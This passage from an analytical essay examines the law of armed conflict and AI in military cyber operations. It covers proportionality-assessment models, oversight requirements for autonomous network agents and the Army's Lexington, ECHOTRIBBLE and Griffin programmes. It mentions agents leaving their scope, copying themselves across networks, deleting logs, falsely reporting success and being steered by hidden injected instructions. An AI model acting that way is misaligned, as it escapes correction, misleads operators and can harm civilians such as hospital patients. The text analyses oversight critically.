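The hospital is also protected regardless of this dispute. Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann (2020), in *Twenty years on*, examine the rules for cyber operations that are not attacks and the special protection of medical facilities. Armed forces must respect and protect hospitals in all their operations, so the task force could not ignore the dispatch system even if it classified the slowdown as less than an attack.

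### How much of the problem comes from AI

Pouw and Pijpers argue in their Lieber Institute article that many legal problems with offensive cyber operations would remain without AI. They trace these problems to cyberspace and to the law's abstract wording, which they regard as a strength because it lets old rules cover new technology. The problems that AI does cause affect every kind of military operation. For example, lawyers have to review weapons that may behave differently after the review.

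Pouw and Pijpers imagine that States A and B use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware finds and disables several military systems without human intervention. The effects spread to civilian systems, with severe consequences for the population, and public support for the war collapses. State A considers the operation an attack and has to assess it under Articles 51, 52 and 57. State B considers it an ordinary military operation, so it does not think the detailed rules on attacks apply, though it still has to take constant care to spare civilians.

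The example supports their argument quite well, because the two states would still disagree about whether using the malware was an attack if people had written and directed it by hand. But State B's position is weaker than it looks, because if the severe consequences include deaths or injuries that State B could foresee, the operation is an attack even on the narrow reading.

In this example, the malware uses AI to choose its own targets, so planners may not know, when they assess proportionality, which systems it will reach. Pouw and Pijpers also warn that a narrow definition of "attack" could encourage states to design operations that stay just below the threshold. AI could make that easier, since a planning tool instructed to maximise disruption without physical damage would search for such operations.

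Denmark and Germany are both NATO members but interpret the legal term "attack" differently. If they shared a targeting tool, it would need to show which state's legal position it was applying. Otherwise, one of them could act on a recommendation that its own lawyers would reject.

### From two routers to a verified target

Target development starts with identifying the system. Software can match the addresses in intercepted traffic with equipment on the provider's network and pick out the two routers in seconds. But an analyst has to check that the addresses still belong to those machines, because the staff's map is three weeks old.

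The next step is to verify what the routers do and who uses them. A model may classify traffic as military from the timing and size of messages, even if it can't read them. For example, traffic might rise each time an air-defence battery moves. That pattern resembles military traffic, but it doesn't show who sent the messages. The staff need a separate source, such as an intercepted order or a rental contract, to establish that the headquarters uses the link.

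They also have to check again shortly before acting, because the provider could move the military traffic to other equipment. In the targeting cycle that Maathuis and colleagues describe, the force confirms the target's identity one last time during phase 5. Until then, an AI tool could monitor the traffic and alert the staff if the military pattern disappeared.

Most lawyers accept that military use can make a shared router a military objective. Its civilian use still matters for proportionality. The Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* distinguishes an external assessment, which covers harm to other civilian objects, from an internal one, which covers the civilian side of the target itself. It argues that internal cases are far more common in cyberspace, and that leaving them out would limit the proportionality rule too much. A tool that counted only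 damage beyond the two routers would miss the hospital traffic running through them.

The staff then map what depends on the routers. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Principle of precautions* recommends assessing the connections between military and civilian networks, looking for secondary effects, and identifying networks that serve specially protected objects such as hospitals. AI is useful because dependencies can be indirect. For example, the ambulance dispatch system might run on a server in another city, but its staff might still need one of the routers to log in. A model comparing thousands of connections could detect this sooner than an analyst would.

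Traffic samples will not show whether the dispatchers have a radio backup and know how to use it, so someone has to ask a person who knows the hospital. The enemy also has a duty under Article 58 to take feasible precautions to protect its own civilians from the effects of attacks. The task force still has to meet its own obligations if the enemy fails to do so.

Article 57 requires planners to consider which means would cause less civilian harm, so the staff need real alternatives to compare.

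| Option | Expected military effect | Risk to the hospital | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the military traffic for six hours | Orders arrive late unless the enemy switches to radio | The slowdown could spread to hospital traffic | The enemy may discover the task force's access |
| Slow it for 90 minutes, while the aircraft are in range | The same during the crossing, but no margin for a delayed flight | Less time for problems to develop, though a crash could still happen at the start | The same |
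| Bomb the headquarters | Orders stop at their source | None through the network, but the blast may harm people nearby | The task force loses a source of intelligence |
| Send the aircraft by another route | None on the link | None | A longer flight, and perhaps other air defences |

AI can simulate each option and find combinations the staff had not considered. It can also help estimate what intelligence the task force would lose by acting, since an intact link may reveal the enemy's plans. *On Explainable AI Solutions for Targeting in Cyber Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2022) includes this weighing of intelligence gains and losses in target development. The commander has to decide what the intelligence is worth, and whether the aircraft can take another route or fly another night.

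### Estimating the harm to the hospital

Suppose the staff choose the six-hour slowdown and forecast how it might accidentally interrupt three services. The expected outage for each service is the probability of an interruption multiplied by how long it would last. The figures are invented.

| Service | Probability of an outage | Length in hours | Expected hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone lines | 0.30 | 2 | 0.6 |
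| Patient records | 0.05 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Ambulance dispatch | 0.01 | 240 | 2.4 |
| Total | | | 4.2 |

The least likely outage, dispatch, contributes more than half of the total. If its probability is 0.03 rather than 0.01, it contributes 7.2 hours and the total rises to 9.0 hours, more than double the original forecast.

Such an error would be very hard to detect in advance. As with the router test, testers would need a long run without failures, in this case 99 independent trials, to reject a failure rate of 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Even if the true rate were 1 per cent, they would get such a run only about 37 per cent of the time. Nobody is likely to have 99 comparable dispatch systems to test. An AI model may still give a precise probability, but that precision is a poor guide to how much evidence supports the estimate.

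The total also does not show how likely the outages are to happen together. If they are independent, the probability of all three happening together is 0.015 per cent (0.30 × 0.05 × 0.01). But all three services use the same routers. If a fault that stops dispatch always stops the other two, the probability is 1 per cent, about 67 times higher. The expected total is 4.2 hours in both cases, but losing telephones, records and dispatch at once would be much worse for the hospital than losing them on different nights.

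Very different risks can have the same expected value. A failure of the telephone lines that is certain to last 4.2 hours and a 1.75 per cent chance of losing dispatch for ten days both have an expected outage of 4.2 hours. Patients could probably cope with the telephone failure, but losing dispatch might kill people, and how many would depend on the backup procedures. Hours of outage are therefore a poor measure of the deaths, injuries and damage that Article 51 covers.

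The commander also has to compare this harm with the military advantage, but the two have no common unit. In *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2025), Maathuis cites Fenrick on the difficulty of quantifying this comparison. An expected outage of 4.2 hours might be acceptable if the slowdown protects a hundred people aboard the aircraft, but excessive if it only saves fuel.

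The military advantage is uncertain as well. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the headquarters will immediately switch to radio, the slowdown has at most a 40 per cent chance of succeeding, while the risk to the hospital stays the same. A forecast that treats success as certain makes the operation look more proportionate than it is.

"Expected" means something different in Article 51 than in statistics. Lawyers ask what harm a reasonable commander would foresee from the information available, and a commander can foresee a serious possibility even if it barely affects an average. The staff should therefore show the three outcomes separately, with a range for each probability. They should also report that the hospital's second connection is still unknown. A working backup could remove most of the risk to dispatch, so finding out whether there is one may be more useful than refining the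 calculation.

### Models that recommend a decision

Maathuis and colleagues built a decision-support model that goes beyond forecasting to advise whether an attack is proportionate. They interviewed 40 military commanders from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, took part in two military exercises, and studied five past operations, including Stuxnet and NotPetya. They found that commanders judge military advantage from experience (one expert relied on "the feeling of knowing the opponent"), while intelligence staff use a set method to estimate collateral damage.

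The model uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For instance, if a target's connection to civilian systems scores 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, "connected" is true to degree 0.50 and "not connected" is true to degree 0.17. Rules that depend on either statement then apply with different strengths, and the software combines their results into a single number, working in three layers.

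| Layer | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the effects | 11 facts about the objective, the target, the cyber weapon and other systems that might suffer | Type and probability of the effects on the target and on other systems |
| Classify the effects | The estimated effects, and whether the operation will achieve its objective | Military advantage, military disadvantage and collateral damage |
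| Advise on the target | Military advantage, collateral damage, and whether each affects people or objects | "Proportional" or "disproportional" |

Military disadvantage means unintended harm to the attacker's own, friendly or neutral forces. The three categories come from the team's earlier *Assessment Methodology for Collateral Damage and Military (Dis)Advantage in Cyber Operations* (2018).

One of the model's rules fits the invented operation quite closely. It rates military advantage as high and collateral damage as low if the operation is certain to achieve its objective, has a high probability of reducing the target's availability, and has a low probability of affecting civilian systems. The final layer's advice would then presumably be "proportional".

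That advice depends heavily on what the staff entered. They have to enter whether the target is purely military or shared with civilians, so the model cannot verify the target for them. They also have to enter whether the operation will succeed, which is one of the main things the commander wants to know.

The model would also miss the error in the hospital forecast. Its "low" band covers every probability up to 25 per cent, so it would rate both 1 per cent and 3 per cent as low. None of the 11 inputs records how long an outage would last, so a two-hour outage and a ten-day one could produce the same result.

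Another weakness is that the model places unrelated categories on a single scale, with "alter" centred at 0.277, "disclose" at 0.388 and "degrade" at 0.499. If one rule predicts that an operation will alter data, and an equally strong rule predicts that it will degrade a service, their average is 0.388. The model would then output "disclose", which neither rule predicted. Averaging makes more sense for categories with a natural order, such as low, medium and high damage.

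Maathuis and colleagues evaluated the model with four military-technical experts, using two invented counter-terrorism operations. In one, a cyber operation would send an armed drone on a random path to stop it from reaching a president. Three of the experts judged this disproportional, and the model classified it the same way. In the other, an operation would disable a fuel pump to keep a ship with chemical weapons in port. All four experts judged this proportional, and the model gave the same result.

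The researchers describe this as an accuracy of 75 to 100 per cent, but the figures are the share of experts who agreed with the model. The experts also supplied the model's inputs, so the comparison was not independent. Tossing a coin for each case would have a one in four chance of matching the majority both times. The researchers tested only the model's broader operational form, which includes harm to privacy and reputation, and not the narrower form they propose for legal assessments. The evaluation shows that the model can reproduce some expert judgements, but it is very weak evidence that those judgements were legally correct.

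The experts may have helped most by suggesting alternatives. For the drone, they proposed interfering with its data link, taking full control of it to land it somewhere safe, or moving the president's speech. The model assesses one target and one cyber weapon at a time, so it could not have recommended moving the speech.

*Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Scharringa, 2025) describes a later model that combines fuzzy rules with a neural network. The network uses training examples to adjust the boundaries between terms such as "low" and "high". One rule classes an attack with few injuries, many deaths, damage to objects and very little military advantage as highly disproportional. Maathuis and Scharringa tested four versions of the model.

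| Possible answers | Civilian harm included | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional or disproportional | Physical | 72% |
| Proportional or disproportional | Physical and psychological | 64% |
| Proportional, or one of three degrees of disproportionality | Physical | 61% |
| Proportional, or one of three degrees of disproportionality | Physical and psychological | 68% |

Even the best version gave the wrong answer in more than a quarter of cases. Maathuis and Scharringa do not state how many cases they used or who decided the correct answers. They also do not report wrongly approved attacks separately from wrongly rejected ones. A commander would need both figures, because a wrong approval could harm civilians and a wrong rejection could leave the aircraft unprotected.

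These models generally assess an operation at one moment, although the facts can change during planning. Maathuis (2026) criticises existing work for treating proportionality as a static threshold. In *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations with Cellular Automation* (2026), Maathuis instead tries a grid of 2,500 cells, each representing a local judgement. At every step, each cell adopts the majority judgement of its eight neighbours.

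The results in the text and table contradict each other. With only physical harm included, the share of "proportional" cells falls from 49 to 2.2 per cent in the text but rises from 63 to 94 per cent in the table. Even without this problem, the design would be hard to justify in practice. Commanders may influence each other, but the law requires them to assess each attack on its own facts, so a majority of nearby approvals does not make an attack lawful.

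For now, such models may be most useful as checklists. They can require staff to write down their assumptions about the target, the civilians and the chance of success, and show which of those assumptions change the recommendation. A confident answer could instead encourage action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something over doing nothing, which Wood and colleagues list among the concerns about decision-support systems. Maathuis argued in 2022 that commanders need to know why a model classifies an operation as disproportional, but they have just as much need for the reasons behind an approval.

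### When the target is an AI system

An enemy's AI system can also be a target. In the invented war, the headquarters might use a decision-support system to assign aircraft to its air-defence batteries. Disabling that system could protect the transport flight, but the same computers might run civilian services.

*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a model for estimating what else an attack on an AI system would harm. The model assumes that the system is already a lawful target. It is an ontology, a formal description of a subject that software can reason about. It contains classes such as "target AI system" and "civilian data destruction", their attributes, the relationships between them, and the particular objects in each case.

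Users describe the target's data, models and connections, then how they plan to attack it. They also enter how long the effects might last, how far they might spread, and how severe and likely they would be. The model can therefore distinguish a short outage from a long one, which the 2020 model could not.

Maathuis and Cools give two rules for turning this information into advice. The data-quality rule flags a decision as risking collateral damage if the target's data-quality score is 0.5 or lower and the attack would produce collateral damage, so somebody must have recorded that damage before the rule can identify the risk. The mitigation rule calls for measures to reduce civilian harm if its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "Severe".

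The researchers demonstrate both rules on an invented operation against an enemy decision-support system that shares computers with hospitals and emergency services. The system scores 0.45 for data quality because its owners have not properly separated civilian and military data. The probability of severe civilian harm is 0.81. Both rules apply, and the model recommends measures such as waiting until the civilian systems can operate separately.

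The demonstration shows that a reader can trace how the rules produced the advice, but not that the advice is right, because Maathuis and Cools chose the inputs and did not compare the results with expert judgements or real outcomes. A staff would also have trouble obtaining the inputs, since it would need to know how well the enemy labels its data. The suggested delay could be difficult too, because the task force could hardly ask the hospital to disconnect from the shared computers without revealing the operation.

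The mitigation threshold is harder to defend. None of the three outages in the telecom forecast has a probability above 0.30, so the rule would not require any precautions, even against a ten-day loss of ambulance dispatch. As written, the rule also applies only to outcomes labelled "Severe", so a catastrophic outcome would need another rule. Article 57 has no such threshold, and the staff must reduce the risk to the hospital if they feasibly can, even when the probability is low.

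## AI agents that act inside networks

If the commander approves the slowdown, the staff still have to decide whether an AI agent will make the changes on the two routers or an operator will make them with advice from a decision-support tool.

An operator has a chance to catch an AI system's wrong recommendation before following it, but an agent that makes the same mistake will have already changed a router's settings by the time anyone reads about it.

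Later steps also build on earlier ones. Suppose the agent mislabels a stream of hospital traffic as military. Every later command to slow "military" traffic then slows the hospital's traffic too, and each command looks correct to anyone who accepts the label. The agent's actions also change the network it is observing. If the provider's equipment responds to the slowdown by sending the military traffic through a third router, an agent told to slow that traffic has a reason to interfere with that router too, although the commander authorised action on only two.

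The operator may also lose contact with the agent. The connection between them may run through the network that the agent is disrupting, or the enemy may cut the connection. The agent could then keep working for hours on a mistaken label while nobody can correct it.

### Five requirements for an agent

The table sets out what an agent would have to do to justify the commander's reliance. The times and percentages are invented.

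| Requirement | Meaning | In the invented operation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in scope | Act only on the authorised systems, in the authorised ways, during the authorised period | Slow the military traffic on two routers for six hours |
| Limit spread | Put no copies on other systems and cause no effects there | No software on a third machine; no slowdown of the hospital's traffic |
| Stop | End all activity on command or after losing contact, and leave the systems in a safe condition | Restore normal traffic within one minute of the order, or ten minutes after the last contact |
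| Leave a record | Preserve a log of every action that the agent cannot alter | The time and setting of each change, stored out of the agent's reach |
| Report truthfully | Tell the operator what happened, including failures and harm | "Military traffic is at 30 per cent of normal; hospital records were slow for four minutes" |

Telling the agent to stay on two routers is a weak way to enforce scope, because it depends on how the model interprets the instruction. The staff could instead pass the agent's commands through a separate program that rejects any command addressed to another machine. This is fairly easy if the agent runs on the task force's own computers, but much harder if it runs on the enemy's machines, where the enemy may control everything around it.

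Such a filter also can't stop every effect from spreading. A permitted command to a permitted router may still slow the hospital's traffic, so something has to measure that traffic and end the operation if the traffic falls.

An agent that halts after changing a setting could also leave the link slow for days. It would be safer to make the slowdown expire after ten minutes unless the operator renews it, so that losing contact ends the operation. Armed drones pose a similar problem. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), by a European Defence Agency working group, says a drone's controls should show people when they have lost the connection and what the weapon will probably do next, such as abort, hover or continue towards the target. The commander of the telecom operation needs to know before the agent starts what it will probably do if it loses contact.

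Multinational guidance on securing AI agents recommends giving them no write access to logs, according to *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, a blog summary by S2i2. The logs should cover the agent's decisions and tool use as well as the prompts and answers. Staff need such logs to check an agent's reports, because agents sometimes report successes they did not achieve.

### How small errors add up

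An agent may need hundreds of actions to finish a task. If each action has a probability *p* of staying within the agent's scope, independent of the others, the chance that a run of *n* actions contains no breach is *p* to the power of *n*. The table shows this chance for runs of 200 actions.

| Compliance per action | Runs without a breach | Average breaches per run |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 2 |
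| 99.9% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.974% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 0.02 |

An agent that stays within its limits in 99 of every 100 actions would still breach them in about 87 per cent of 200-action runs. To keep 95 per cent of runs free of breaches, it could breach its limits only about once in every 3,900 actions. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need 59 consecutive runs without a breach, or 11,800 actions.

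Real mistakes are rarely independent. An agent with a wrong label tends to repeat the same breach, while one with correct labels may make none. If the two breaches per run in the first row came in bursts of ten, about 82 per cent of runs would have no breaches and the rest would have ten or more. The average would still be two per run, so the staff also need to know how breaches cluster. A few short tests on one friendly network could easily miss the conditions that set off a burst.

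### Capability and reliability

An agent is capable of a task if it can succeed at it, and reliable if it does so within its limits nearly every time. An agent that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. That may be enough for a criminal with ten possible victims, but the task force has only one night and one link. Repeated attempts also increase the risk of a breach. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of going out of scope, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one in ten will do so.

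Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point make the same distinction in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026). They reviewed the field over three months of weekly expert discussions. Even the most capable models they considered needed several trials to complete attacks with many stages, and a real defender who notices the first attempt may block later ones. They also found no benchmark that tests how well an agent judges whether an action is worth the risk of exposure.

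Some of their evidence is already out of date. They cite a score of zero for GPT-5.2-Codex on a benchmark of realistic multi-stage attacks, but newer agents have since broken into real organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to attack it, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*. Agents also broke into Australian government computers that year.

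A capable agent can still be poor at staying within the scope of its orders. In a hypothetical test, agent X completes its mission in 60 per cent of runs but goes out of scope in 30 per cent, while agent Y completes its mission in 50 per cent and goes out of scope in 5 per cent. An armed force that chose on capability alone would pick X, even though it goes out of scope six times as often.

### Stuxnet's built-in limits

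Programmers tried to build limits into cyber weapons long before AI agents. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, checked for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment before interfering with anything. Its makers also limited how many computers it could infect from a single removable drive and gave it an expiry date of 24 June 2012.

In *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet by late September 2010, roughly 40 per cent of them outside Iran. The conditions that restricted its attack to a particular target appear to have prevented physical damage elsewhere, but owners still had to remove the code from their machines, and researchers around the world could study it.

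Stuxnet limited its destructive effect much better than it limited its spread. A test that checked only for damage to the wrong equipment would have missed this. An agent needs separate limits on where it may run, what it may change and when it must stop.

The conditions that triggered Stuxnet were fixed, so an analyst with the code could work out what it would do on a given machine. An agent might instead be told to find "the air-defence communications system" and use a language model to decide which machines fit that description. It could treat two nearly identical routers differently because of the text it found on them. This flexibility could also help, since an agent can examine a machine more closely before acting. But the staff would need to test the agent's judgement, because they could not predict it from the code.

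### Where stealth conflicts with records and reports

A force that acts inside an enemy's network usually wants to stay hidden. An enemy that discovers the agent early may switch to radio before the aircraft arrive. The force may also want to use the same access again.

Keeping a log can expose a hidden agent. The enemy may find the log if the agent stores it on the router, or notice the messages if the agent sends each entry to the task force. If the agent deletes itself and its log, the commander has little evidence of what it did. The hospital's engineers also lose information they might need to repair a fault, which could prolong the harm.

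The need to stay hidden also makes it harder for an agent to report truthfully. A short message such as "task complete" reveals less to the enemy than a full report, but it omits whether a hospital lost service. The commander may draw the wrong conclusion from a true message, and without a log nobody can check what happened.

Having the agent stop when it loses contact presents the same difficulty, because the agent must hear from the operator regularly to know it is still in contact. Suppose each contact carries a 1 per cent chance of discovery. The table compares two contact schedules for the six-hour operation.

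| Contact | Number of contacts | Chance of discovery | Longest time without control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ten minutes | 36 | 30% | 10 minutes |
| Every hour | 6 | 6% | 1 hour |

Hourly contact makes discovery much less likely, but a mistake could affect the hospital for up to an hour before the operator can intervene. The commander has to choose between these risks, because an agent that makes contact only once an hour can't reliably stop within a minute of an order.

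To reduce the conflict, the agent could store an encrypted log and send it when the operation ends, or the task force could record every command on its own side of the connection. The second option is better because the record survives if the agent is lost. However, it requires the task force to direct the agent from its own computers, which creates more traffic for the enemy to notice.

### Task Force Lexington

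US Army Cyber Command has two programmes that handle human control very differently. Task Force Lexington, set up in April 2026, has about ten people who build agents and train each one for a job that humans already do, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. It took them about 45 days to create and train agents that mimic human workflows, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. By October, the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to Lawrence (2026) in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*.

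Lieutenant General Eubank explained in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* that each agent has a job qualification record, as a human operator would, and that people watch it on its missions. The agents began in a sandbox, and the command has gradually let them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Ceder reported for Military Times that a governance board decides which tasks the agents may later do unsupervised. For now, humans answer for all the risk. Eubank told DefenseScoop, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf."

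The command starts with narrow permissions and extends them as evidence accumulates, which fits the requirements above fairly well. The main doubt is whether the evidence is good enough. Eubank said in October that no agent had yet strayed, according to The Vanguard USA, but he did not give the number of runs or actions. Fifty-nine clean runs would support a claim that the breach rate is below 5 per cent, while five would support very little.

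When an agent makes a mistake, people teach it the right way and it "retrains itself", in Eubank's words. The new version may fix that mistake but introduce another, so the old test results no longer show whether it is reliable. Passing a cyber course designed for humans is also doubtful evidence that an agent is qualified. The course does not have to test whether students know what a hospital is for or when to question an odd order, because people usually know these things already, but an agent may not.

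It is also unclear how humans review the agents' work. Eubank said that humans are "in and on the loop". A person in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. MeriTalk reported that he also described daily check-ins between the agents and their human teams. Daily check-ins can help teams find a mistake and stop it from recurring, but they can't prevent an agent from making a harmful change between check-ins.

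Eubank told DefenseScoop that the command had "purposely" avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost and partly over concerns about AI governance. Outsiders can therefore learn little about Lexington's agents from public tests of those models, and they cannot judge how the agents behave unless the command publishes its own results.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

The second programme is ECHOTRIBBLE, officially the Agentic C2 Framework Tool. Army Cyber Command is developing it with an Army technology centre and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defence nonprofit in Georgia. Some of the evidence is public. The rest comes from documents for contractors that Biddle obtained for The Intercept (*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, 2026).

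| Evidence | Details |
|---|---|
| Public notice and CFIC's project page | A tool that navigates infrastructure on its own and identifies and neutralises "threats or targets"; it "must operate with minimal human oversight" |
| Contractor documents, as The Intercept reported them | Mainly offensive missions; operators set the first triggers for where and what to attack; agents copy themselves to other devices, report as little as possible and delete themselves afterwards |
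| Not known | Whether a working tool exists; how the Army would limit spread, stop an agent or preserve a record |

Help Net Security reported that the contractor documents use "neutralise" to cover disabling a target temporarily, disabling it permanently and deleting it from a system. These effects could cause very different amounts of harm. An agent allowed to choose among them would have far more freedom than one allowed only to slow the telecom link for six hours.

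"Minimal human oversight" could mean only that the agent chooses the technical steps after commanders approve each mission and its target. The operators' triggers fit that reading. But the phrase sets no measurable limit, and a contractor could also take it to mean that nobody should be able to intervene once the agent has started.

The planned self-copying is plausible, since agents in Anthropic's experiments have replicated across a network, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. In the vendor presentation seen by The Intercept, an agent on one laptop finds other possible targets on the same network and makes copies for them. Without a limit on the number and location of those copies, ECHOTRIBBLE could repeat Stuxnet's problem with software that also selects its own actions.

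The Army received 65 papers for the programme and chose five companies to present their proposals in early October. It selected one candidate on 8 October for a future contract, according to KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, also reported the choice. The selection is evidence that the Army means to pay for a prototype, but not that the prototype works or that anyone has used it.

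Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about preventing unintended damage. It may have safeguards in classified documents, and early requirements often change. Still, outsiders have no published limit on how far an agent may spread, or rule for what it does if it loses contact, that they could assess. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons provides neither because it excludes cyber capabilities.

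The two programmes could eventually give their agents similar levels of autonomy. Lexington's staff want to reduce their agents' guardrails step by step, and ECHOTRIBBLE's developers might add human checks after early tests. For now, Lexington's agents must prove reliable before they get more autonomy, while ECHOTRIBBLE's project page makes autonomy a condition from the start.

### The case for machine speed

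Supporters of autonomous agents argue that people are too slow to defend a network against AI. In a 2026 exercise with technology companies, the Army imagined an adversary whose attacks adapted to the Army's defences faster than humans could respond (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*). Eubank told reporters that telling people to patch faster was "just unrealistic" in such conditions (Breaking Defense, 2026). Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, a senior Army staff officer, said that adversaries already work at machine speed while the Army defends its network at human speed (TechRadar, *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*).

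The exercise is weak evidence of how fast real adversaries are, because the Army set the adversary's speed in the scenario. Dotterrer and colleagues describe a real case from September 2025 in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into several networks at once with little human direction. The model made mistakes, but the attackers still succeeded. A defender who needs an hour to approve each response would struggle against many such attacks.

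Speed is also useful in ordinary work. According to Ceder, Eubank said that an agent had done in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, which is about ninety times faster in calendar time. He did not say how many errors the agent made or how long people spent checking its work, so the real saving could be much smaller.

The Army wants to use that speed in Project Griffin, its programme for autonomous cyber defence. It chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The agents will respond to threats within limits that a human operator sets. Their possible actions range from temporary firewall blocks to software patches.

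Griffin's published requirements are much closer to the five above than ECHOTRIBBLE's are. The Army wants a complete audit trail, adjustable confidence thresholds, a "master kill switch" that works within seconds and an "undo" function, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. The agent's commands go through security tools that the Army already runs, so the Army can enforce limits outside the agent, which an attacking force can rarely do on an enemy's network.

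These controls can't remove all the harm from a mistake. The kill switch stops only pending actions. If an agent makes two changes a second, and an operator takes 20 seconds to notice a problem and five to stop it, the agent will have made 50 more changes. The undo function might restore a blocked account, but it can't make up for a supply order that the account's owner missed while locked out.

False alarms also matter more when software acts on them. In the earlier example with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, the detector produced 90 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so an agent that responded to every alert would take more wrong actions than right ones. Griffin's confidence thresholds could reduce the number of wrong actions, for instance by allowing a brief block at a lower confidence than a permanent one. This works only if the agent's confidence is well calibrated on the Army's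 own network.

Training is another obstacle. Dotterrer and colleagues report that many defensive agents learn in simulations with complete information about the network, while real defenders have partial and delayed data. Many of these agents also need retraining if the network changes size. Agents built on language models adapt more easily, but an attacker can hide instructions in the text these agents read. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, worries that vulnerable agents "roaming around" would give adversaries more to attack.

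Autonomous defence becomes even riskier if the agent responds outside its own network. The European Defence Agency working group warns that a system may mistake harmless behaviour for an attack and that a counter-attack may hit bystanders, including people on life support. In the invented case, an agent that struck back at the address the supply-system break-in came from would hit the telecom provider and might miss the intruder.

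### What the critics fear

Critics of ECHOTRIBBLE doubt that its agents could make the choices such missions require. Geekweek's *USA chce AI do cyberataków na wrogów* reports that David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told The Intercept that building autonomous systems to "neutralise threats" was extremely dangerous given the known limits of current AI methods. His objection applies to almost any agent with that task, however carefully the Army chooses its target.

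Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, is more concerned with the route an agent takes to its target. "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" he asked, according to Tom's Hardware. An adversary might run its operation through an American water utility, and an agent chasing the adversary could disable the utility as well, even if operators chose the target correctly. Restricting the agent to a list of permitted systems would help, but the list can't be complete in advance if the agent has to find its own way through an unfamiliar network.

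William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, compares an agent with a 19-year-old Marine corporal. The armed forces trust the corporal with live ammunition partly because a person knows enough about the world to recognise when to hold back. Marcellino thinks current public AI technology lacks this knowledge.

Dotterrer and colleagues point out that agents may avoid some errors that people make under stress. But when one tired soldier makes a mistake, others usually don't repeat it, whereas a hundred copies of an agent share the same weaknesses and could all make the same mistake within minutes. A fair comparison would therefore have to include how many systems each mistake affects as well as how often it occurs.

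Pugh responds to such concerns by arguing that bad actors will use the technology whatever rules the United States adopts, so its own forces can't let "potential fears" hold them back, MeriTalk reported. Dotterrer and colleagues add that rules need to draw on experience from real use, which nobody can gain without deploying the agents. Both points support careful use of agents, especially to defend the Army's own network. They do much less to justify minimal oversight of an attack, because an adversary's speed does not make every planned operation urgent.

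In the telecom operation, for example, the staff know the night of the flight well in advance, so a person has time to approve the exact changes to the two routers. They need machine speed mainly to end the slowdown if the hospital's traffic starts to fall. A simple monitor whose only permitted action is restoring the link could do that without an agent.

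## Assessing effects after an operation

By morning the telecom link is back to normal after the six-hour slowdown, and the transport aircraft have landed safely. The commander still doesn't know whether the operation helped, because the aircraft might have landed safely without it.

Assessment staff use two kinds of measure. A measure of performance covers what the force did and whether it completed its task. A measure of effectiveness covers changes in the enemy's behaviour or capability, or in the wider situation. Both definitions come from American doctrine, quoted in a declassified U.S. Cyber Command briefing (2016). For the telecom operation, a measure of performance might be whether the new settings applied to both routers, and to nothing else, from 22:00 to 04:00. A measure of effectiveness might be the share of the enemy's orders that reached an air-defence battery within five minutes.

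An operation can score perfectly on performance and still achieve nothing. Whether a change counts as effective also depends on the operation's aim. *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) recounts how American forces interfered with communications from a headquarters of the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq. The group's leaders moved to their backup command posts, which revealed the posts' locations, and the coalition then ordered strikes. In the telecom operation, by contrast, a switch to the backup would be a failure.

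### Four levels of damage

Cyber Command's briefing divides damage assessment into physical damage, functional damage and the state of the target system, much as NATO does. The briefing also includes the mission as a fourth level.

| Level | Question | Measure in the invented operation | Why a good result could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | What state are the routers in? | Settings on both routers, read every minute | New settings may not slow anything |
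| Function | How much military traffic can the link carry? | Share of normal capacity | The enemy may have had little to send |
| Wider system | Do the batteries get orders in time by any route? | Minutes from sending to receipt | A battery can fire on standing orders |
| Mission | Did the aircraft cross safely? | Aircraft lost or fired at | They might have crossed safely anyway |

It is easier to collect evidence about the target than to work out what that evidence means for the mission. The task force can read the settings of a router it controls, but it can't easily find out when a battery commander received a message. A busy staff may therefore report on the routers and leave its own commander to assume what the effect on the mission was.

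### Operation Glowing Symphony

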